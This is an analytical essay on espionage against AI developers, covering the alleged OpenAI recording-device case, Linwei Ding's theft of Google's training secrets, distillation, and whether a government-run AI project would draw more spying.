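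Using a spy inside the company most resembles Soviet espionage in the 1940s. Intruders can also break in remotely from another country by stealing passwords or exploiting software flaws. They need no sympathizer inside the company and no courier, so the friendships and political loyalties that brought the Soviet Union its atomic spies matter much less. A rival can also copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. This method, called distillation, requires only the access that the company sells to customers.

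### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found one in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television, according to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026). Executives often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

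FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. He faces one charge, which the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept oral communications. The maximum sentence is five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Wall Street Journal's coverage. As of early December, prosecutors had not publicly charged him with economic espionage, stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

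Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which dates the installation to about 28 September. The complaint alleges that on 5 October cameras filmed Alfozan entering the room without authorization and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room. OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

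Prosecutors have pointed to Alfozan's connections with Saudi Arabia. He planned to fly there on 12 October with his wife and baby son on one-way tickets. After his arrest, his wife and son left for Qatar on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought. The defense answered that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, that he had used no military funds, and that Alfozan often booked one-way flights. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay Alfozan's bail, whatever the amount, which the judge compared to a blank check. The offer looks odd, but a consulate might help a citizen in trouble without having employed him as a spy.

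Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi royal family exchanged frequent messages with Alfozan and tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties* reports that he responded warmly but wanted to stay at OpenAI until his shares had fully vested. At face value, this was a job offer. If Alfozan had been a source for Saudi intelligence, the service would presumably have wanted him to stay at OpenAI, as the KGB wanted Boris Podolsky to stay in America. But a prince who was recruiting engineers might not have known he was a source.

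The equipment also looks more like an amateur's than an intelligence service's. The device in the FBI's photograph carries the brand of a firm known for selling electronics parts to hobbyists, though OpenAI called it sophisticated. Prosecutors say that Alfozan used his wife's account to ask a chatbot how to build and encrypt a recorder.

In October the FBI was considering whether he had collected information on his own initiative to offer to the Saudi government. If so, he intended to volunteer, as Theodore Hall did, and his case would be weak evidence of what Saudi intelligence had ordered its officers to do.

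On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation wasn't over. They had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, according to the CNBC report in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Dozens were recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many about what "may be trade secrets". Prosecutors also alleged that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded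 meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

These allegations would make the case against him more serious, but they concern what he took rather than who wanted it. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were due to argue for this on 3 December. In their motion, they relied on his ties to Saudi officials to argue that he might flee, which is easier to prove than that he worked for those officials.

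### Linwei Ding and Google's training machinery

The prosecution of Linwei Ding has gone much further. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account. He copied them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

The material described the chips, data centers and software that Google uses to train large AI models, so it was more like the plant drawings that Russell McNutt supplied than like the design of a bomb.

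A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* accused him of secretly working for two Chinese companies at the time. Prosecutors later added charges of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

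On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's seven espionage convictions. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding's seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stand, and each carries a maximum sentence of ten years. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". By October Ding was appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

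Ding's motives seem to have been mainly commercial. Prosecutors said his thefts began while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He negotiated to become its chief technology officer, then founded his own company and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

The Chinese state appears in the case mostly as a source of rewards. In presentations to investors, Ding stressed that national policy favored AI. At the end of 2023 he applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai city government and promised to help China get internationally competitive computing power. He applied months after he had finished uploading the files, so the application can't have prompted the thefts, though he may have expected such a reward earlier.

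This is very different from the KGB's orders to its New York station. A government that rewards people for bringing advanced technology home may get some stolen technology without telling anyone to steal it. Ding's case suggests that it would also be hard to convict anyone of spying for that government.

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese startups, for taking part in or supporting the theft. The law it used covers serious theft of American trade secrets, whether or not a foreign government ordered it. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage, two months after the judge had acquitted him of it. Later accounts similarly described the Army's hundred suspected espionage cases as confirmed.

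American prosecutors have proved that a foreign state directed an employee of a private technology company, though not one that develops frontier AI. The Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes a manager at Twitter who took bribes to obtain information about users for Saudi Arabia and its royal family. A jury convicted him of acting as a foreign agent. The Saudis wanted information about Twitter's users, not its technology, so the case doesn't show how governments choose which technology to steal. Nor is the conviction evidence that Alfozan is guilty of anything, although Saudi Arabia comes up in both cases.

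### Copying a model by questioning it

To distill a model, a developer sends it large numbers of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar answers. AI companies do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor that does it without permission can gain some of the original's abilities without having its weights or knowing how its maker trained it. The imitation may be worse than the original at anything the questions didn't cover.

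In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were systematically distilling the most advanced American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as an "attack" in which attackers capture a model's outputs and try to understand its reasoning before training a different model.

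The warning is good evidence that Chinese companies want what American companies have and will make an effort to get it. It is weaker evidence about Chinese intelligence services, because an AI company has strong commercial reasons to copy a better product whether or not Beijing encourages it.

Distillation is much more like Amtorg's open purchases of American machinery than Klaus Fuchs's spying. The copier doesn't have to recruit an employee or break into a building, because the model's owner wants people to use it and the copier's questions may look like any other customer's. An AI company can limit how many questions each customer asks or block customers it suspects, but it can't stop answering questions without giving up its business.

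Adding distillation to a count of espionage cases would therefore be misleading, because the count could rise sharply while the number of foreign agents inside AI companies stayed the same.

### Attacks and weak defenses

A successful theft may mean that the thief tried hard or that the target was easy. In July 2026, according to DiMolfetta, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. The officials assumed that China is trying hard, but they were mainly criticizing the agencies' performance. If the agencies improved, thefts might fall even if China tried just as hard.

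Google's loss is better evidence about its defenses than about China. Ding spent about a year moving confidential files to a personal account, and prosecutors indicted him almost two years after he began. A thief whose work was "feeble" should have been easy to stop. A foreign service with trained officers could probably have done better, so Google was vulnerable in 2022 and 2023, but the case doesn't show that such a service was trying.

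OpenAI's record is mixed. Its search team found the device within about two days of its installation, if the dates in the complaint are right. OpenAI says it then restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of its offices while it coordinated his dismissal with the FBI. Yet he allegedly walked back into the executive room on 5 October, which Forlini calls a continued breakdown in security. Prosecutors also claim he had recordings from throughout September, which is more worrying. If they're right, he had been recording people at OpenAI for weeks before anyone noticed, since the device behind the television was installed only at the end of that month.

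OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The conversations he allegedly recorded could still have been valuable, because plans and training methods come up in meetings. No limit on network traffic would have stopped someone from leaving the building with a recording.

The companies have been tightening security, partly by hiring former government employees. Constantin, citing a Financial Times report of 24 November, writes that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to wall off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

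Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has hired people from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes a former senator and a former two-time deputy director of the CIA.

These companies have reinvented some of the Army's methods, including compartmentalization and surveillance of employees. The measures show that the companies take the threat seriously, and perhaps that they neglected it before. But the measures are poor evidence of how many spies there are, because a company would take the same ones after a real attack or after reading about an attack on another company.

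The companies' best public evidence that they are targets comes from Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission before its shares went on sale in November. The company wrote that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join. The filing deserves some weight because a company can be sued for false statements to investors. But companies also list every danger they can think of in these documents, so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one. Someone who applies under a false name may also be more interested in the salary than in the company's secrets.

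### What public cases miss

The public record is probably least complete for network intrusion. Alfozan and Ding already worked for the company, so neither had to break in. A company might never learn that someone had copied its weights. If it did, it might tell only the government, which might keep quiet to protect its sources. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence that intrusions are rare.

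Clumsy spies are also more likely to be prosecuted. Someone who leaves his wallet in a bag with a recorder is easier to catch than an employee who listens in meetings he is entitled to attend. Investigators may also look hardest at people with obvious foreign ties. Ding and Alfozan are both foreign nationals, but of the six known spies in the American atomic project, all except Fuchs were Americans.

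Public lists of espionage cases may make private companies look more popular with spies than secret government programs, because thefts from companies are easier to discuss openly. Everyone knows that OpenAI exists, so prosecutors could announce Alfozan's arrest within days without revealing a secret project. A trial of Clarence Hiskey in 1944 would have exposed the Manhattan Project. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, took the FBI's speed and its public announcement as signs of how much was at stake for the government and the AI companies.

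Many of the people who describe the threat also gain from it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the Alfozan case showed why President Trump's creation of a "Super Intelligence Force" was so important. He used an arrest on a charge of illegal recording to argue for a national program before anyone had shown that another country was involved. AI companies can use espionage to argue that they are national assets, and OpenAI also advertised that its own models had helped it understand the device and identify the employee. Strider sells companies intelligence about foreign threats, so it gets more business when they are more afraid of spies. Its chief executive says large technology firms are targets "in the same way" as countries.

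They may all be right anyway. Some have access to evidence the public lacks, and an interest in a conclusion doesn't make it false. Others have reasons to play the threat down, such as companies that have lost secrets and lawyers for the accused.

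## Whether a government AI project would attract more espionage

Theft from private AI companies has become one of the main reasons people give for nationalizing them. In a nationalized project, a government would own or direct the most advanced AI development, though companies might still do much of the work. The debate is mostly about whether the government would protect the technology better, and less about whether its involvement would attract more spies.

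### The security case for a national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). AGI is AI that can at least match people at every kind of mental work. The commission's sentence is about reaching AGI first rather than keeping the work secret.

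Leopold Aschenbrenner had made the argument from security a few months earlier in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and thought security alone was, in a sense, reason enough for one. He imagined something like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing, not necessarily researchers on the Army's payroll. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

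In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that getting the chance of model weights being stolen down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". An unnamed security expert had told him that even after a crash security program by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority. Aschenbrenner thought a government project would be more secure because the government can vet employees intensively, imprison leakers, put guards around data centers and draw on the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers. He admitted that the government's own security record wasn't perfect.

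The expert's estimate is a guess that assumes China is trying as hard as it can in both cases. It contradicts the claim that spies get into state programs more easily for the same effort, but it doesn't show whether a takeover would make China try harder. Aschenbrenner expected China to try harder because it would come to understand what AI could do, no matter who owned the AI.

He also thought that the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies might finally push Washington into a takeover. If he was right, historians could easily get the causation backward and blame the national project for attracting the heavy spying around it, when the spying had helped create the project.

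Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, are even more pessimistic about the companies. They work at the consultancy Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and researchers at the leading laboratories. They concluded that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of the leading American labs. One researcher told them that colleagues joked about working at "the leading Chinese AI lab". Most of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out long passages, so outsiders can't check much of this. The joke is decent evidence that employees thought their security was poor, but very weak evidence of theft.

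Like Aschenbrenner, they expect a national project to face sabotage and perhaps outright attack. They call its future data center "a magnet for sabotage". A former special forces operator told them that equipment costing under $20,000 could destroy a key part of a data center. They say the damage could close a $2 billion facility for six months or more. Sabotage could also help thieves, because a rushed project might move its work to a less secure building.

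But Harris and Harris predict much the same for a private company. If one came close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at everything), they think China would wait until the last moment, then steal the model and wreck the company's equipment. So in their scenario, how close a developer is to success matters more than who owns it.

They also don't want the military to run the project. They would give overall supervision to the Department of Energy, a civilian department that traces back to the agency that replaced the Army in 1947. Most of the specialists they asked, including people in government, doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving research from day to day. The custody claim, that military control in particular draws or helps spies, would hardly apply to a project like that.

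### Doubts that custody would be enough

AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) starts from a scale of five security levels for AI models, drawn up by researchers at RAND, a policy research organization. The highest level is meant to stop foreign services that have a thousand or more people and could spend years on a single operation. Such a service might attack the network while recruiting employees at every rank, tampering with hardware before delivery, and measuring a building's electrical emissions for clues about the models inside. A former Israeli intelligence officer told Harris and Harris that meeting this standard would be "really hard".

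AI Frontiers considers people a bigger security weakness than buildings. Vetting failed to stop Edward Snowden from leaking the secrets of the NSA, one of the most secretive agencies in the world. Anne Neuberger, who was the NSA's chief risk officer after the leak, said the agency responded by requiring two authorized people to approve risky tasks and by monitoring its staff for unusual behavior.

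However, the article overstates how well the original Manhattan Project vetted its employees. The Army handled clearances, and it cleared David Greenglass, who spied for the Soviets. The article instead credits the FBI with rigorous background checks on each of nearly 129,000 employees. A planner who believed this might conclude that thorough vetting doesn't work, when the Army never really tried it.

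Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, and asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. She warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving the work with companies would. She proposes, among other measures, a division to track rival countries and plan for emergencies, including the theft of model weights. She also cites RAND's finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. She thus allows that the government may be needed but may also fail. Forethought similarly left open whether better protection would outweigh stronger motives to steal.

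Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, and notes how common they have become in government. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning about giving individuals too much power, but she also stresses that AI companies release their models to the public, which has no nuclear equivalent. This matters for espionage because outsiders can study how a released model behaves by using it.

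In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Tooze (2026) complains that people choose analogies whose endings comfort them. The West managed the nuclear arms race, so anyone who compares AI to it is implicitly assuming that the AI race will end well too. In a Chinese column for Caixin, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), he points out that AI grew out of search engines and advertising, in private companies. The private phase of the uranium work lasted about a year. A government that nationalized AI would take over a mature industry with customers, shareholders and foreign staff, whereas the Army built most of its project from nothing.

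### How far Washington's role goes now

The US government became much more involved with the AI companies in 2026 without taking any of them over. In June President Trump signed an executive order letting federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The models came back on 1 July.

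That is a great deal of power over who uses a private company's model and when, but it does not include custody of the model. A government tester can question a new model for a month while its weights stay on the company's computers, in the care of people the company hired. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over Anthropic as a supplier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The Army did not face this risk with Los Alamos, which was part of General Groves's Manhattan Project.

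Foreign governments may not draw this distinction as carefully. The White House has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, as Tooze's column notes. By August it was working with companies on secret safety measures (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), while lawmakers complained that its strategy was "ad-hoc". An intelligence officer in Beijing could reasonably report that an American state program already exists.

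If rivals respond to what they believe about a program, the United States may already face some of the extra spying that nationalization would attract, without the protection it would bring. A formal takeover would then add less new spying than it would have in 2023, because some of the increase would already have happened.

### Which wartime mechanisms carry over

In 1942, Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing, a clue that the research had become secret. A scientist would learn little from a similar silence now, since the leading AI companies had mostly stopped publishing their advances by 2024. But a government takeover would be noticeable because well-known researchers would leave their jobs and companies might withdraw products. The spending would also be impossible to hide. Groves could hide his early spending in the Army's engineering budget, but Harris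 and Harris cite expected infrastructure spending of $300 billion in 2025 by the big computing companies, almost a fifth of annual federal discretionary spending.

A takeover would show other governments that Washington considered AI decisive. This would matter mainly to governments that still had doubts, and China probably isn't one of them. It announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure within days of OpenAI's announcement of its Stargate data-center project in January 2025. A takeover might still change what kind of attack Beijing would risk, since damaging a weapons project can look more justified than damaging a company.

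A government AI project might not need a workforce as large as the Manhattan Project's. Aschenbrenner's core team would number a few hundred, about as many people as had broad knowledge of the bomb. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's study of security levels, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the harshest restrictions would cover only small groups. There would also be no draft, so AI engineers could refuse to move, whereas Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and George Koval arrived because the Army could send soldiers wherever it liked. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, predicted that if the government ordered engineers to rural North Dakota, they would join a startup instead.

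However, haste could do the same damage as the draft did. A standard government background check can take months or years, and Harris and Harris think official clearances are too slow for a race. They recommend faster private checks, which they believe could be better. They may be right, but project leaders under pressure would also be tempted to make exceptions for people they couldn't do without, as Groves did for J. Robert Oppenheimer.

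By one count, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. A company can employ them with little formality, but a secret government project might have to turn many of them away. Excluding people by origin would be a crude defense, since five of the six known spies in the American atomic project were Americans. It can also help a rival country. The United States deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen in the 1950s over unproven allegations, and he went on to build missiles for China.

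Employing allied staff would bring back the vetting problem that let Klaus Fuchs into the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner wanted a coalition of democracies to pool its best scientists, and Google DeepMind, one of the leading laboratories, is in London. American officials would have to investigate British employees themselves or accept the British government's word, as the Army did with Fuchs. A purely American project would avoid this problem but would still depend on allied equipment. According to Harris and Harris, a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers. These chips run even when the server is off, so a spy who tampered with them wouldn't need a colleague inside the building. Private data centers use the same chips, so this weakness isn't specific to state ownership.

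Ideological volunteers are the hardest group to predict. No foreign government today has nearly as much support among Western scientists as the Soviet Union had in the 1940s. But someone who isn't a Communist could still reason as Theodore Hall did. He didn't want only one country to have the bomb, and a researcher might not want only one government to have superintelligence, especially if officials described the project as a race for military advantage. That researcher would have less reason to object to a company that sells its model worldwide.

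Someone who feared American power could give the material to journalists or post it online, where every rival could read it, rather than take it to a foreign embassy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes formal channels for dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers, mainly so that warnings about dangerous AI reach the project's leaders. These measures might also mean that fewer employees see leaking as their only option. No public AI case so far involves a motive like Hall's, so this is a guess about how people would behave in a project that doesn't exist yet.

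Secrecy would interfere with prosecutions less than it did in Clarence Hiskey's case, because the public would know that a nationalized AI project existed. Since 1980, American law has had procedures for using classified evidence in criminal trials. The government might still drop a case to avoid confirming what a spy took or how investigators caught him. But it could threaten potential spies with much heavier penalties than a company can.

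### What is new about stealing AI

AI Frontiers notes that copying a model's weights is trivial for anyone with unrestricted access. The thief can also be in another country, so a government would have to be good at defending computers as well as vetting people.

State control could help most by keeping models away from the public. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets. A project that never sold its model would close that route and stop rivals from training imitations on the model's answers, but it would give up the revenue. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything. They suggest letting investors profit from models that the project can sell safely, but selling them would bring back some of the risk.

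AI is also already well known. The KGB had to learn from gossip and British documents that there was an American program worth watching, whereas any foreign engineer can use current AI products and see roughly how fast they are improving. Because so much is public, nationalization would reveal less, and only the weights, the unpublished methods and the plans are worth stealing.

Money and nationality have more or less replaced Communism in the public cases. Linwei Ding hoped to build a company, and prosecutors have stressed Abdulrahman Alfozan's Saudi connections without establishing a motive. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab could offer an American researcher $100 million instead of using a spy. Government control could make accepting such an offer illegal and much riskier. But it could backfire if it replaced company shares with government salaries, because people with valuable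 shares have a reason to stay and a lot to lose.

Research from 2021 on nuclear espionage drew several lessons for AI, but progress since then has changed most of them. One was that spying would matter less if AI improved mainly because companies built bigger models, since a rival would need computing power more than ideas. Companies did build much bigger models, but the trained model is stored in a file, and whoever steals it doesn't have to repeat the computing that produced it. Methods have also stayed valuable. Aschenbrenner thought the methods still to be discovered before AGI could be worth as much to China as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

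Another lesson was that spies have trouble stealing tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which ideas are promising. AI may be weakening this protection, because models now do part of the research. As early as February 2025, employees of the leading labs told Harris and Harris that AI had written as much as half of their company's code. A thief who copied a model that was good at AI research would get some of a good researcher's judgment too. Aschenbrenner most feared that a model able to automate AI research would be stolen just before progress sped up.

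The 2021 work listed nationalism, money and a belief in open software as likely motives for AI spies. The first two fit the cases so far. Belief in open software hasn't played a visible part, perhaps because people who hold it can work for a company that publishes its models.

It also warned that theft shrinks the leader's advantage, which leaves the leader less time to make its technology safe. The argument still seems right, but it was easier to make when the United States looked comfortably ahead. Preventing theft can only protect whatever lead exists, and Harris and Harris describe Chinese labs as genuine contenders even without espionage.

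The last warning was that secrecy might make AI more dangerous by hiding faults from outsiders, and that strict vetting might drive conscientious people away. That concern is more practical now that the White House and the companies are discussing safety measures in secret. A national project would have fewer outside critics than companies with public products. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes replacing those critics with an internal audit team and a board that could halt the work, but board members would also need clearances.

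### More attempts against better defenses

More determined thieves could cancel out the effect of better protection. If each attempt at theft succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The numbers below are invented.

| Attempts | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
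| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 30 | 4% | 71% |
| 30 | 3% | 60% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.35% | 10% |

Suppose a private company faces ten espionage attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If the government takes over and rivals triple their attempts, the project must cut each attempt's chance of success to about 3.5 percent, roughly a third of the company's, just to keep the overall risk the same. At 4 percent, the project is more likely than the company to suffer at least one successful attempt, even though each attempt is less than half as likely to succeed. At 3 percent, it is slightly less likely to suffer one.

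Aschenbrenner's goal of a single-digit chance of theft is far more demanding. With thirty attempts, each attempt's chance of success would have to be below about 0.35 percent. With only ten, the limit would be about 1 percent.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose the project has a 30 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success if the flaw exists and none if it doesn't. The average attempt still has a 3 percent chance, but the chance of at least one theft in thirty attempts is about 29 percent, compared with 60 percent if the attempts were independent, because the successes are concentrated in the cases where the flaw exists. Learning can raise the chance of theft. A foreign service that fails twenty times may know much more about the defenses by its next attempt, unless the defenders have also learned from the failures.

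Merging companies changes the calculation again. If three companies each faced ten theft attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that a rival would steal from at least one of them would be 96 percent. If a single merged project faced the same thirty attempts, but each had only a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of a theft would fall to 60 percent. But a theft from the merged project might be worse, because it could expose the best methods of all three companies. If the companies' models were so similar that a rival needed to steal only one, the case for merging would be much stronger.

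Nobody knows the real numbers, and an "attempt" could be anything from a fake job application to a five-year operation. The formula is mainly useful for correcting two common mistakes. People who favor a national project sometimes assume that better security settles the matter, and opponents sometimes assume that the prospect of more attacks does.

With AI, the number of espionage attempts could also depend much less on how many officers a service employs. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the administration in June that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but not unique, according to the Associated Press. If many models can do this, a rival might launch thousands of cheap attacks on companies and government projects alike. Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first, so the group wanted the government to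 lift its restrictions.

### Whether the government can keep digital secrets

Critics of government security can point to a claim by Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

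An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a milder account (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public can't tell which version is closer to the truth.

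Even in Warner's version, the agencies had agreed to the test. Highly secure systems are often disconnected from outside networks, so a foreign hacker might have to get someone into the building before using the flaws that Mythos found. It is also sensible for agencies to look for their own weaknesses. Still, if Mythos found serious flaws so quickly, moving model weights onto a classified network would not necessarily make them safe.

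Senator Mark Warner has also criticized staff cuts at CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. The agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to his office's *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026). Later that month the homeland security secretary promised to rehire 600 people, which Warner welcomed in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Secretary Mullin’s Pledge* (2026). Warner is an opponent of the administration, and CISA probably wouldn't guard a secret AI project anyway. But the episode shows that government security depends on budgets and elections, and a ten-year project would have to get through several of each.

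Tangermann (2026) reports in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that the NSA's internal network for classified communication went down in November, although sources told CNN there was no evidence of an attack. The outage is a reason to worry about the network's reliability rather than about theft.

An older but more relevant failure is the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government, which *Situational Awareness* lists among the achievements of foreign hackers. Clearance files contain details of people's finances, friends and families, which a foreign service would want when choosing whom to bribe or threaten. A nationalized project would need files like these on everyone it cleared, so vetting would reduce the risk of hiring a spy but create a smaller risk that stolen files would help a foreign service recruit one.

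These examples don't show that governments are worse at security than companies, because the public hears about breaches more often than about secrets that were kept. The companies' record isn't reassuring either. Russian hackers stole emails from Microsoft executives, along with government emails that Microsoft was hosting. Government and company targets overlap, and a national project that took over the companies' staff and computers would inherit many of their weaknesses.

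Timing may therefore be the most practical objection to a sudden takeover. Harris and Harris know of several teams studying whether an existing data center can be made secure enough for superintelligence. The teams' preliminary answer is no, so the project would have to build a new one, and some of the parts have waiting lists of several years. Rivals could react the same week the project was announced. Until the new data center was ready, the project might face thirty attempts with defenses that still let one in ten succeed, which in the invented example means a 96 percent chance of at least one theft.
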